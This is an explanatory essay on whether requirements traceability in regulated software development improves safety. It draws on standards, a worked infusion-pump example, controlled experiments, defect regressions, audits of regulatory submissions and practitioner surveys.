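# Does requirements traceability improve safety or mainly produce paperwork?

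## What requirements traceability is and what it is meant to prevent

Requirements traceability is the practice of linking each requirement, a written statement of what a system must or must not do, to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. Companies that build medical devices, aircraft and cars keep these links because regulators and standards bodies ask for them, and a sizeable industry sells software for the job. The work takes a lot of labour, but it is much less clear whether it makes the products safer or mainly produces paperwork for inspectors. Lawmakers have recently begun to place similar documentation duties on developers of AI systems, so the answer matters outside the industries that started the practice.

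### Links, directions and the matrix

The usual definition of requirements traceability comes from a 1994 study by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, which involved about a hundred practitioners in one large organisation. They defined it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", in both directions, from its origins through development to deployment, use and later revision. Rempel (2016) quotes this wording in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, a dissertation on how to check the quality of traceability links, but prefers a broader definition. It covers links between any two work products of a software project and includes their purpose, which is to answer questions about the product and how it came about. Both definitions describe an ability, and much of the dispute over paperwork is about projects that have this ability but never use it.

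The basic unit of traceability is the trace link, a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Forward tracing follows these links from a requirement to its design, code and tests, and backward tracing follows them from a piece of code or a test to the requirement that justifies it. According to *SWE-052*, the traceability entry in NASA's software handbook, a team tracing forward can find requirements that nobody has tested and design elements that nobody has coded, while a team tracing backward can find "orphans", pieces of design or code with no parent requirement. The team then has to decide whether an orphan is superfluous or whether someone forgot to write the requirement down.

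A trace matrix is a table of all these links, and people use it mostly to look for empty cells. The trace record is all the links that a project keeps or hands to a regulator. Rempel lists the common ways to store links: a note in one document that points to another, a hyperlink, a matrix, or a dedicated database. A textual note works in only one direction unless someone writes a matching note at the other end. A single database for everything avoids that problem but takes a great deal of effort to set up when each team uses its own tools.

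Commercial tools store the links, report missing ones, and flag those that may be out of date. To find missing links, the team defines which kinds of item must connect to which, and the tool lists every requirement that lacks, say, a test. Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*, a vendor's account of its own product, calls this definition the "relationship model". When someone edits the item at either end of a link, the tool marks the link as suspect until a person has looked at both ends and cleared the mark. This helps with change impact analysis, which means working out what else a change will affect before making it. Some tools also propose links automatically, with mixed accuracy.

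### What the standards prescribe

The central document for aircraft software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. Developers who follow it break system requirements down into high-level software requirements and then into low-level ones, and they document the links between levels and to the test cases. The central document for cars is ISO 26262, whose Part 6 covers software. Developers who follow it link each safety requirement to its source, to the parts of the design that fulfil it and to the check that verifies it.

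Medical device software has both an international standard, IEC 62304, and extensive guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) recommends that manufacturers trace software requirements to system requirements and the risk analysis, the design to the software requirements, the code to the design, and the tests to both code and design, with most links running in both directions. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005) describes what manufacturers should submit before they may sell a device. For software whose failure was unlikely to injure anyone, it waived the design specification and the architecture chart but still called for a traceability analysis. The current version, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), no longer lists the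 analysis as a separate document. It instead recommends that manufacturers make the links visible across the documents they submit and describe the processes and tools they use to maintain them.

In 2002 the FDA recommended six kinds of traceability link. Each kind applies to every item concerned, so a product with a thousand software requirements may need several thousand links, and someone has to revisit them whenever the product changes. NASA tells its projects to make one named person responsible for the matrix because the upkeep is so laborious. It requires managers of its most critical classes of software to maintain six kinds of link, but managers of some less critical classes need to maintain only three. Many manufacturers fall well short of such prescriptions.

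Very little of this is law in itself. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with US airworthiness regulations. A manufacturer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) takes the same position in Europe, and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and be approved by the agency for the product in question. The standard is therefore voluntary but hard to avoid in practice, because a company that declines it has to justify its own method from scratch. ISO 26262 has no legal force of its own either, but carmakers commonly write it into their contracts with suppliers.

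For medical devices, the FDA labels both of its current guides non-binding and explains that "should" in them marks a recommendation. IEC 62304 appears in the FDA guide as a voluntary standard, and a manufacturer may declare conformity to named clauses of it instead of describing its own development practices. Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is binding and requires manufacturers to validate their software. Since 2 February 2026 it has also incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, which requires manufacturers to document how they will trace design outputs back to design inputs. Manufacturers that sell medical devices in the United States therefore have a general legal duty to trace, but the detailed list of links is still only advice.

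### One requirement, three ways to break it

An invented example shows what traceability can and cannot catch. An infusion pump delivers fluid or drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Air in the tube is dangerous, so the manufacturer writes a requirement that the pump must stop when it detects an air bubble larger than 50 microlitres. The FDA suggests giving every hazard, requirement, design element and test its own identifier and tracing from one to the next. A fragment of the resulting matrix might look like this.

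| Hazard | Requirement | Design | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZ-07 (air reaches the vein) | SRS-112 | SDS-31 | air_monitor | SYS-58 | pass |
| HAZ-09 (blocked tube) | SRS-118 | SDS-33 | block_monitor | | |

SRS-112 is the bubble requirement. SDS-31 is the part of the design in which the pump compares each bubble with a stored limit and stops the motor if the bubble exceeds it. The module air_monitor contains the code and the limit. In SYS-58, a tester sends a 60-microlitre bubble down the tube and checks that the pump stops. The table shows that the second row has no test.

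If the programmer types 500 instead of 50, the software does not do what its requirement says, which is an implementation error. The first row of the matrix does not change, because the code cell records only that a module exists for SRS-112, not the number inside it. The tester finds the error by running SYS-58, when the bubble goes through and the pump keeps running. The matrix helps, because an empty cell for SYS-58 would have prompted someone to write a test, as will presumably happen for the blocked tube. The link also shows the tester where to find the correct expected result. The FDA holds that this result must come from a predefined specification, and a tester who took the limit from the code instead would write a test that the wrong code passes.

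But traceability deserves no further credit, because the rest depends on the quality of the test. A tester in a hurry might send a full millilitre of air down the tube. That is twice the mistaken limit, so the pump stops, the tester records a pass, and the pump ships with the error even though its row in the matrix is complete.

In a requirement error, the software meets its stated requirements, but a requirement is wrong or missing. Suppose the code correctly enforces the 50-microlitre limit, but that limit is tolerable for an adult and too high for a newborn. Every cell in the matrix is full and the test passes, yet the pump will let a 45-microlitre bubble into an infant's vein. The matrix records whether the items are connected, and here they are. There is a small chance that backward tracing will expose the error, since a reviewer who follows SRS-112 back to HAZ-07 and reads the analysis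 behind it might notice that its author considered only adults. But the link only leads to the right page, and the reviewer needs medical knowledge to spot the problem.

A missing requirement is somewhat easier to find than a wrong one. If the hazard list includes air in an infant's tube but no requirement is linked to it, the empty cell shows the omission. If the designers built a special mode for infants that traces to no requirement, the mode shows up as an orphan. The FDA recommends tracing the design back to the requirements to find where the requirements are insufficient. A hazard that nobody thought of has no row, so there is no empty cell to show that its requirement is missing.

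Suppose the manufacturer learns about the infants and lowers the limit to 25. An engineer edits SRS-112 and someone is supposed to edit the code, but nobody updates SYS-58. This is a change error, in which somebody changes one item without following the effects through to the items linked to it. It is hard to catch because the old test uses a 60-microlitre bubble, which stops the pump even if the programmer forgot to lower the limit from 50. If the team keeps its matrix in a spreadsheet, the row shows no sign of the problem.

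When someone edits SRS-112, a traceability tool marks the requirement's links as suspect, including the one to SYS-58, which a table cannot do. A reviewer can then open the test, see that testing at 60 does not verify the new limit of 25, and rewrite it. The reviewer can also clear the mark with a click. If the same release tidied the wording of two hundred other requirements, the reviewer faces hundreds of marks, nearly all of them harmless, and the one on SYS-58 looks like the rest. The tool also marks only linked items, so a nurses' manual that still gives the limit as 50 gets no mark unless somebody linked it.

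### Four different claims

People who recommend traceability tend to combine several separate claims. NASA's list of reasons for it includes versions of the four that matter here: engineers can see what a change will affect, projects can give objective evidence that they comply with standards, fewer errors surface late in development, and the risk of system failure goes down. Each of these could be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

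If traceability helps engineers, those with links to follow should find the relevant code sooner or miss fewer of the places that a change affects. An experimenter can test this fairly directly by giving the links to some engineers and withholding them from others.

Traceability helps inspectors almost by definition. A reviewer who has to judge a pump from a stack of documents can start at HAZ-07 and reach the test result in a minute or so. The FDA openly describes its recommendations as a means to facilitate its own review. Inspectors would benefit even if no engineer ever opened the matrix, but the benefit is limited. An inspector who checks the pump with the adult limit finds a full row and a pass, which shows only that the project keeps its records in order.

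Traceability can help engineers without reducing the number of errors in the finished software, since they may use the help to save time and leave just as many errors behind. The FDA comes close to claiming that traceability reduces defects when it calls software validation and related good practices a principal means of avoiding defects and the recalls that result from them (a recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product already sold). But traceability is only one of those practices, along with testing, design reviews and control of document versions. Companies tend to adopt them all together, which makes it hard to tell which ones reduce defects.

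The strongest claim is that traceability reduces harm, meaning fewer people hurt or killed, because it is true only if the defects removed are ones that injure people. The pump with a limit of 500 could kill someone, and a decent test written because of an empty cell would prevent that. But if serious accidents come mostly from requirements that were wrong or missing, as with the infants, a company could trace diligently and remove many implementation errors while the number of injuries hardly changed.

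## Experiments and project data on whether traceability reduces errors

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran the main experiment on whether trace links help engineers. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), they had 71 people work on real maintenance tasks in two existing programs and supplied trace links for half of the tasks. People with links finished a task 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. These results carry some weight because the researchers decided which tasks came with links, so the difference can't be due to more diligent people choosing to use them.

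### Finding the code to change

*Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article by Antony for the tool vendor itemis, describes the experiment. Subjects were given four tasks for each of two programs, the project scheduler GanttProject and iTrust, a web application for medical records. The GanttProject tasks came from bug reports in its issue tracker. For iTrust, the researchers compared older and newer descriptions of what the system should do and turned the differences into change requests. The 71 subjects completed 461 tasks, or six to seven each.

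All participants used the same navigation tool. When a task came with links, the tool listed them in a separate window, and clicking one opened the source file and highlighted the relevant part. The researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct. They accepted any solution that resolved the bug or achieved the desired outcome, even if it differed from the original developers' solution.

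Without links, a task took 889 seconds (about 15 minutes) on average, and half of the solutions were correct. With links, it took 678 seconds, and 74% were correct. The headline figure of "50% more correct" therefore means 24 more correct solutions per hundred tasks, which is a large effect for a simple list of clickable links.

The subjects sketched their solutions on paper instead of writing code, because the researchers wanted to test problem solving separately from programming skill. The experiment therefore measures whether someone can find the right part of an unfamiliar program and work out what to do there. In the infusion pump example, an engineer who has to lower the bubble limit would go straight from SRS-112 to air_monitor, the module that holds the limit, without searching for it. The experiment doesn't measure coding mistakes, such as finding the right line but typing 500 instead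 of 50, and a subject could earn full marks without considering the test or the nurses' manual. It covers one part of what goes wrong when people change software, though probably an important part.

Mäder and Egyed's abstract calls the 71 participants "subjects", while Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, call them practitioners. If many were students, the gain for working engineers could be smaller. Familiarity with the code probably matters more than job title, though. Both programs were other people's work, and links are most useful to someone who does not know where things are. An engineer who has maintained the pump for five years already knows where the bubble limit is, but a new hire does not. Nor does anyone else once the original team has left, as often happens with products that stay in service for decades.

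Two earlier papers report on the experiment with 52 subjects. In *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance*, Mäder and Egyed (2012) found that links made people 21% faster and produced 60% more correct solutions. In *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, they add that people benefited immediately, without training, and navigated the code differently when they had links. All three papers use the same design, and the 2015 paper looks like an enlarged version of the earlier two, so it is safer to count them as one experiment than as three that agree.

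### Checking a design against its safety requirements

Traceability links might also help inspectors. A tidy trace record makes it quicker to find things, but it is less clear that it makes an inspector's verdict more accurate. *SafeSlice* (Falessi, Nejati and colleagues, 2011) points out that an assessor deciding whether a design meets its safety requirements must in principle consider the whole design, although only small fragments of it may be relevant to safety.

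The same group built a tool to extract those fragments from designs in SysML, a graphical language for drawing a system as diagrams of its parts and activities. Engineers first link each safety requirement to the design elements that fulfil it. An algorithm then follows the links from one requirement and keeps only the elements it reaches, plus enough context to understand them. The researchers call the result a slice. Nejati (2015), in *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing*, says that the team proved the slices sound, meaning that a requirement that holds in the slice also holds in the full design. In a case study on the interface between software and hardware, slicing removed about 70% of the operations and half of the activity steps that an inspector would otherwise have had to read.

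Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014), in *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, then tested whether slices improve inspection. They planted faults in a design and split a class of master's students into two groups. One group received only the design, and the other also received the slices for the requirements they had to check. Students with slices made more correct decisions, were unsure less often and spent less effort. Nejati describes the benefits as strong but gives no figures.

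This experiment is the closest to a regulator's work because the task is a safety judgment. But the students received much more than links. From a row in a trace matrix, an inspector can see that SRS-112 belongs with SDS-31, but still has to open the design and find the relevant part. In the experiment, software had already found it. The result therefore supports tools that use trace links to find the relevant parts of a design, but it doesn't readily extend to the tables that manufacturers typically print for regulators.

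The researchers also introduced only faults that made the behaviour or structure of the design incorrect, and the students compared the design with the requirements. This resembles catching an implementation error at the design stage. An inspector working this way could notice that SDS-31 compares the bubble with the wrong limit, but would approve the limit that endangers infants, because that error is in the requirement.

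### Links that cost nothing and are always right

Both teams prepared the links themselves and supplied them ready-made. By contrast, Rempel describes traceability in current practice as an ad hoc effort that project teams rarely plan and often add as an afterthought, and notes that people make mistakes when creating links, which often go undetected.

For a rough estimate, suppose a project has correct links for two thirds of its code and none for the rest, and the results of the maintenance experiment carry over exactly. Engineers would then solve 74% of tasks correctly in the linked part and 50% elsewhere, or 66% on average. The missing links would remove a third of the gain. Wrong links could do more damage than missing ones, because an engineer who trusts a wrong link spends time in the wrong file and may change the wrong thing. Even the correct links in the experiment did not suit everyone.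 Antony quotes one subject as saying, "Sometimes traces confused me." Neither team tested what happens when some links are bad, although most engineers work with such links.

Creating links also takes time. Nejati's team spent about 40 person-hours drawing the diagrams for the case study and creating 65 links covering 30 safety requirements. In the maintenance experiment, links saved 211 seconds per task. At that rate, a team would need about 680 maintenance tasks to save 40 hours. This estimate is crude, because the two figures come from different systems and the 40 hours include the drawing.

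Counting avoided mistakes lowers the break-even point considerably, to about 130 tasks. This assumes that every wrong solution takes an extra hour to find and redo, which is surely a low figure for a medical device. At that rate, 24 fewer wrong solutions per hundred tasks save another 14 minutes per task. The case for links therefore rests mainly on correctness, and the speed-up that vendors put first is a minor part of it. It also depends on how often the product changes. A team that updates its software every month will reach 130 tasks fairly soon, but one that rarely changes a device after shipping it may never get there. Neither break-even estimate includes the work of keeping the links up to date.

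Briand and colleagues accept this reasoning. They consider traceability worthwhile only where it brings a significant advantage for a particular goal, weighed against the cost of creating and maintaining the links. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of a workshop of traceability researchers, reports one group's discussion of a further problem, the timing of the benefits. A developer who links a code change to an issue in the project's tracker benefits immediately, because the issue closes. The benefit of a full set of trace links may come only much later, at certification, when the person who made them may well be working on something else.

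### Defects in real projects

An experiment with 15-minute tasks cannot show the effect of years of tracing on a product's defects. The main study of whether traceability reduces defects is *Preventing Defects* (2017), in which Patrick Rempel and Mäder examined the records of 24 medium to large open-source projects.

They focused on four activities that developers carry out while implementing requirements and that depend on links. For every component of every project, they measured how far the existing links made each activity possible. As a hypothetical example, if an activity needs a link from each of a component's ten requirements, and seven of those links exist, the component scores 0.7. The score measures only completeness, so a link to the wrong place counts as much as a correct one unless someone checks it.

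Open-source projects rarely keep a trace matrix, so researchers usually have to reconstruct the links. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) explains that they build these from connections between commits (saved changes to the code) and issues (tracker entries for bugs and planned improvements). Developers typically make these connections by typing the issue's number into the commit message. Researchers can then work out which code belongs to which improvement or bug.

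Rempel and Mäder related the completeness scores to defects with a multilevel Poisson regression. Poisson regression is a standard method for outcomes that are counts, such as 0, 3 or 12 defects. "Multilevel" means that the model allows for the grouping of components into projects, since two components of the same project tend to resemble each other. In its simplest form, the model looks like this:

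log(expected defects in a component) = baseline + b × completeness + project term

The baseline is the same for all components. The project term shifts all the components of a project up or down together, because some projects have more defects than others. The researchers want to estimate the coefficient b, which has a multiplicative effect on the number of defects because the left-hand side is a logarithm. An analyst can add terms for anything else that should be held constant, such as component size.

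If b were −0.7, a value invented for illustration, raising completeness from 0 to 1 would multiply the expected number of defects by e^(−0.7), or about 0.5. A fully linked component would then have about half as many expected defects as an unlinked one. A more realistic improvement, from 0.4 to 0.8, would multiply expected defects by about 0.76, reducing eight to about six.

Rempel and Mäder found that more complete links were associated with a significantly lower defect rate for three of the four activities. The exception is interesting because standards tend to require links without distinguishing between them. The non-significant result for the fourth activity fits a common suspicion among engineers that some links are useful and others exist to satisfy auditors, though it does not prove that the links for that activity are useless.

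Mäder interprets the findings as causal. In the summary that Antoniol and colleagues print, he writes that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate in a component". *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) had drawn the same conclusion from a preliminary version of the work. The data do not support a causal claim.

A regression can show a large benefit from tracing even if links have no effect on defects. Suppose two developers on one project are each in charge of a component of the same size. The careful developer types an issue number into nearly every commit message, and also tests thoroughly and asks colleagues to review the code. Completeness is 0.9 and the component has two defects. The hurried developer does none of this consistently, so completeness is 0.3, and the component has six defects. A regression on these two components returns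 a b of about −1.8. The project term doesn't correct for the difference between the developers, because both components belong to the same project. If a manager then orders the hurried developer to raise completeness to 0.9, the model predicts a fall from six defects to two, but the component still has six because the developer has changed only the commit messages.

Open-source developers who link their work mostly do it by choice, and they tend to have other good habits. A traceability rule also produces links from developers without those habits. Even if the association in the 24 projects is strong, it may be weak evidence of what happens when a regulator makes links compulsory.

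Differences in how difficult components are to build could be similarly misleading. A 2017 paper, *Traceability metrics as early predictors of software defects?*, examines an automotive application on the hypothesis that defects are more common where one component implements many requirements, or where one requirement is spread over many components. If that is right, and such components are also harder to link completely, they will have both incomplete links and many defects even if neither causes the other.

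Bias could also run in the opposite direction. Researchers often assign a defect to a component by finding the commit that fixed it, which works only if the developer mentioned the bug in the commit message. Some defects therefore go uncounted when developers are careless about links. If the counts for the 24 projects were made this way, badly linked components appear to have fewer defects than they do, and the true association is stronger than the measured one. Outsiders can't tell which of these biases is largest. A company could learn a lot by requiring complete links for a randomly chosen half of its components and counting defects in both halves a few years later.

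Jama Software's *Requirements Traceability Measured & Benchmarked for the First Time* covers a far larger data set of more than 40,000 projects. It reports that projects with higher traceability scores run their tests and detect defects faster. The same doubts about careful teams apply here, and Jama has an interest in the result because it sells a traceability tool. Finding defects faster is also not the same as having fewer of them. It would be a benefit if it meant that defects were found before release, but a correlation with speed does not establish that.

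### How much other evidence there is

The literature on traceability is large, but very little of it tests whether traceability works. Tian and colleagues collected 63 studies, published between 2000 and 2020, on the use of trace links in maintaining software, and graded the evidence in each. In 36 of them, the evidence was a demonstration or a toy example. Ten were academic studies such as laboratory experiments, ten were studies in industry, and two described techniques that companies had put into practice. Three relied on expert opinion, and two gave no evidence. The 63 include the study by Mäder and Egyed, so they are not entirely separate evidence.

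The numbers look more favourable if one counts claims. Of the 63 studies, 38 describe traceability as helpful for working out the effects of a change. But most of these studies proposed a new technique, and people who have just built a tracing tool are less likely to report that tracing doesn't help. Researchers wrote 60 of the 63 papers alone and the other three with practitioners. Tian and colleagues conclude that the field needs strong evidence from industry, and report that many companies hesitate to adopt traceability because its costs and benefits are unclear.

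*Empirical Studies on Software Traceability*, by Charalampidou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, covers 155 studies published up to the end of 2016. It also finds that the field concentrates on new ways of creating links. The main benefits reported were correctness and maintainability. The paper states that there is "ample evidence" for the benefits of traceability, but its three examples mostly concern *potential* benefits and things that links would make possible. Writing about traceability often treats "could help" as "has been shown to help", which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

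At the 2017 workshop, some participants wanted researchers to measure whether people finish a particular task faster with the links, as well as how many of the true links a tool finds and how many of its proposals are correct. Mäder asked for further studies of other activities, such as change impact analysis. No other team seems to have published a repeat of the maintenance experiment since then, including in 2025 and 2026, and no null result from a comparable experiment has turned up. The absence of null results is only mildly reassuring, because most researchers in this field are testing their own inventions.

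None of these studies measured harm. Tian and colleagues sorted the benefits researchers report into eight groups, including saved time, easier change and easier reuse of code, but none of the groups is fewer accidents or injuries. The defect counts from open-source projects don't measure harm either, because a misplaced button counts the same as a fault that loses a user's data.

Links from a requirement back to the people, analyses and documents that gave rise to it have the best chance of exposing a wrong requirement, but neither experiment included them. Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) studied these links in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, using a literature review and a qualitative survey, and found that the benefits depend strongly on the practitioners, their tasks and the project. However, a qualitative survey cannot show how many wrong requirements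 the links expose or miss.

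## What manufacturers actually deliver

The engineers in the maintenance experiment worked with correct links that researchers had prepared, but regulators rarely receive links that reliable. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mäder, Jones and colleagues examined the trace records in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA and found nine widespread problems. They wrote that such records are often weak, "casting doubt rather than confidence" on the product. The "traceability gap" is researchers' term for the difference between the links a standard prescribes and the links a project has.

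### Ten submissions to the FDA

Every manufacturer had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance on what to submit, but almost every submission had serious deficiencies when judged against it, according to Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015), in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*. The recurring faults were missing trace paths, missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail.

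A trace path is a route from one kind of item to another, for instance from hazards to requirements and on to tests. If the infusion pump's manufacturer never linked hazards to requirements, that path is missing, and a reviewer can get from HAZ-07 to SRS-112 only by reading both documents. A missing link is a smaller fault, where the path exists but one item lacks its link, like the blocked-tube requirement that has no test. A redundant link connects two items that the record already connects by another route, such as HAZ-07 directly to SYS-58. It does no harm until someone replaces the test in one place and forgets the other, and then the reviewer finds conflicting links.

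Links at the wrong level of detail are the hardest to spot by counting. If the manufacturer links SRS-112 to the whole 200-page design document instead of to SDS-31, the matrix cell is filled and the link is accurate, but the reviewer still has to find the right page.

These faults made it hard to understand why individual links existed, and they affected the FDA's ability to judge a product's safety in good time. A poor record slows inspectors down and may leave them less sure than before, so traceability helps them only if the record is good. Ten submissions are a small sample, though, and they show only what manufacturers sent to the FDA. A company may keep better links in its own tools.

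### Seven projects against their standards

A year later Rempel, Mäder, Kuschke and Cleland-Huang published *Mind the Gap* (2014), an audit of seven safety-critical projects in the car, aviation, medical and space industries. They compared each project with the guideline for its industry: Part 6 of ISO 26262, DO-178B, the FDA's submission guidance, or ECSS-E-40, a European standard for space software.

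To compare a guideline's prose with a project's link data, the researchers first extracted a model from each guideline, in effect a diagram with a box for every type of item and an arrow for every prescribed link. For example, a rule that developers must trace software requirements to system requirements, and tests to software requirements, becomes three boxes and two arrows. The researchers then checked which arrows had matching links in the project's records.

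Rempel later described a general version of the comparison, which has four steps. The assessor collects the project's links, works out which types of item they connect, matches these types to the ones in the model, and looks for problems. The matching takes judgment, because a company may use "feature description" where the guideline's term is "high-level requirement". An assessor who misses the match will report a whole path as absent when the company has only used a different name for one type of item.

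Each of the seven projects lacked between 63% and 100% of the trace paths that its guideline prescribed. According to Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre that hosted a seminar on this gap in 2015, all the projects had made some attempt to comply. A project that lacked every prescribed path had presumably recorded other kinds of links.

One of the seven, GeneAuto, lacked 80% of its links. GeneAuto translates engineers' graphical models into program code for uses that include aircraft, and its developers planned to qualify it under DO-178. Andres Toom, who presented the project at the Dagstuhl seminar, described it as a fairly mature prototype whose requirements became clear only during the work. The team did not explicitly trace code or tests to requirements, because it considered rigorous links at every level "not that useful at that stage". In QGen, the follow-up project, developers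 wrote the detailed requirements as notes beside the code, so that anyone who changed one could easily update the other. The 80% figure therefore comes from judging a prototype by a standard for finished aviation software. It is still evidence of the order in which people work, since the team built first and left most of the tracing for later.

Two limits of the audit probably make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers used projects whose records were publicly available, and companies that sell pacemakers or braking systems seldom publish theirs. They may also have missed links that a team kept elsewhere. The FDA submissions, however, came from commercial manufacturers and contained the same kinds of fault. The two studies are not fully independent, because Mäder and Cleland-Huang worked on both, but together they make it hard to doubt that the gap exists. Its typical size in commercial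 products is much less certain.

### Why the gap persists

Jane Cleland-Huang explained at the Dagstuhl seminar why manufacturers deliver only some of the required links. Standards prescribe links between almost every pair of item types but give only weak reasons for each, so engineers leave out those they see no point in. Certifiers tend to accept the incomplete set, which teaches companies that it is enough. The tools are also laborious, because someone has to drag and drop each link into place and later deal with the suspect marks by hand. In conversation, practitioners told her that they frequently add traceability as an afterthought, mainly for compliance.

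If she is right about the weak reasons, the absence of some links may not reduce safety. Both audits checked projects against prescriptions, which may differ from what the projects need. Cleland-Huang suggested that certifiers rethink their lists and that developers might do better to concentrate on links between hazards, safety claims, and the evidence for those claims. This is the logic of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For the pump, the links from HAZ-07 to SRS-112 and on to the result of SYS-58 would come first, and many others would need to be justified.

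She bases her claim that certifiers accept incomplete records on experience, not on a count of accepted submissions, and some certifiers do object. Nejati, who worked with certifiers of ship and energy systems, told the same seminar that the links between safety requirements and design often lack the detail an inspection needs. Suppliers then have to repair the links, which can be very expensive and may still produce a poor result. Certifiers may insist only on the links they need for their own inspection.

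Gilbert Regan, who studied medical device companies in Ireland, stressed that many of them are unsure which links to create and how to create them, because they are very small, have little experience with tracing, and have to follow several standards whose traceability requirements differ. His explanation calls for a different remedy from Cleland-Huang's. These companies need guidance, which will do little for a company that understands the rules and thinks most of the links are pointless.

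### Who records the links and who uses them

Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, surveyed 55 software practitioners and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also answered the survey. Of the 47 who trace at least sometimes, 57% said one reason was that they expected a benefit, and 49% said one reason was that they were required to. In a 2013 survey that asked about the same reasons, 80% said they expected a benefit.

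Among respondents who build safety-critical systems, 65% traced because of a mandate and 47% because they expected a benefit. For everyone else the figures were 40% and 66%. This pattern is consistent with regulation producing links that engineers do not value, but fewer than 20 respondents worked on safety-critical systems, and neither difference is statistically significant. About two thirds of the safety-critical group also said that tracing in their projects is mostly ad hoc, compared with about half of the others. This is more surprising, since one would expect regulated work to be more orderly, but that difference is not statistically significant either.

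Cost was the main obstacle for 80% of respondents, but only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. That 37% may be too low for the industry as a whole. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, Reddit and email, and those who answer a survey about traceability probably think better of it than their colleagues do.

The interviews help explain why people can value tracing and still not do it. A product owner at a small software company said that those who benefit are "not the people who pay the costs most of the time". A project manager in the car industry said that if a project skipped tracing, no manager would notice unless someone carried out a safety assessment.

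These complaints date back to at least the late 1990s. Ruiz and colleagues cite a study from that time in which some companies traced only because they had to, and their managers called it a "necessary evil", while others used more advanced methods and saw strategic value in tracing even where nobody required it. A 2005 study of nine projects attributed poor tracing to the lack of direct benefits to the people involved.

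Engineers might value trace links if the links were complete. Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017), in *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*, studied a company whose links were nearly complete after years of work to improve them. The company makes industrial automation systems with more than a million lines of code and holds a safety certificate under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Before changing any code, its engineers must fill in a form with 12 questions, including which documents the change affects and which tests they need to repeat. Trace links are supposed to make this sort of task easier.

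Of the 14 people interviewed, three found the links very useful for this work and three found them no help. The rest considered them somewhat useful or had no strong opinion. One engineer complained of having to look up a document's number in one tool, search for it in another, and then open a second document and a third. Others knew the links by heart or worked on components small enough to remember. One used a trace matrix and often accepted its links despite doubting that they were complete. The company maintained links in both directions, as the newer edition of the standard required, but none of the 14 seems to have followed them backwards from tests to requirements. A manager said that maintaining both directions had made upkeep more expensive but was necessary for compliance.

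Borg and colleagues expected the engineers to value the links more. Familiarity with the code probably explains much of the difference from the maintenance experiment. Opinions are also weaker evidence than results, because an engineer who works from memory may miss an affected document without finding out. The study did not check the accuracy of the completed forms.

### Links added at the end

At the 2017 workshop of traceability researchers, the organisers asked the audience how and when projects update their trace links. Antoniol and colleagues record one answer as "Before certification by an unlucky guy". Others wrote "rarely" and "when forced". These were researchers' impressions, not a survey of companies, but they agree with what practitioners told Cleland-Huang. Even links that a team creates early tend to go out of date, because developers reorganise the code without updating them.

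A link's usefulness depends on when it is added. A link added in the last month of a project cannot have helped an engineer find the right module in the first year. It can still reveal that a requirement has no test, which is useful if there is time to write one. But the person filling in the matrix is under pressure to find something for each cell. They may be tempted to enter an old pump test for the blocked-tube requirement because it raises the pressure in the tube, even if it doesn't check that the pump stops. The finished record would look the same as one that the engineers had used throughout the project.

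Rebuilding links late can also fail outright. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) reports such a failure at a large telecommunications company. Testers there suspected that their quality assurance effort did not match the quality that users saw. The researchers wanted to identify the requirements with weak tests, but there were no links showing which tests belonged to which requirement.

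The company did link requirements to issue reports, so the researchers tried an indirect route from a requirement to its issue reports, from there to the commits that fixed the issues, and from the commits to the tests. But only about 10% of issue reports mentioned a commit. They then searched commit messages from 2016 to mid-2020 for issue report numbers and found few, although the company required developers to use a template with a field for them. They read 50 randomly chosen messages and found that automatic tools had filled in most of the templates. The researchers had to give up their original goal.

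Fucci and colleagues point out that the company nonetheless ships systems with millions of lines of code to satisfied customers, and they suggest that the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability. The case supports this only in part. The products include billing and mobile payment systems, whose failures are less dangerous than those of an infusion pump. The study did not compare the company with a similar one that kept links. The project began because testers doubted the quality of what they were shipping, and without links, neither the testers nor the researchers could find out which requirements the tests did not cover.

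### What the gap means for evidence on outcomes

If companies typically trace in part, late and mainly for approval, recall counts and other records from industries that require traceability do not show how well complete traceability works. Suppose that complete tracing would halve the number of implementation errors, and that every prescribed path contributes equally. The best project in the 2014 audit, which had 37% of its paths, would then have about 18% fewer errors than with no tracing, and a project with none of its paths would see no reduction. Differences in products, staff and testing would easily hide effects of that size.

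Treating all links as equal contributors is a simplification, since some matter far more than others, but the problem affects both sides of the argument. A device that injures patients despite its trace record does not show that thorough tracing fails, because its manufacturer may never have traced thoroughly. A good safety record can't be credited to tracing either if most of the links were missing while the engineers did their work.

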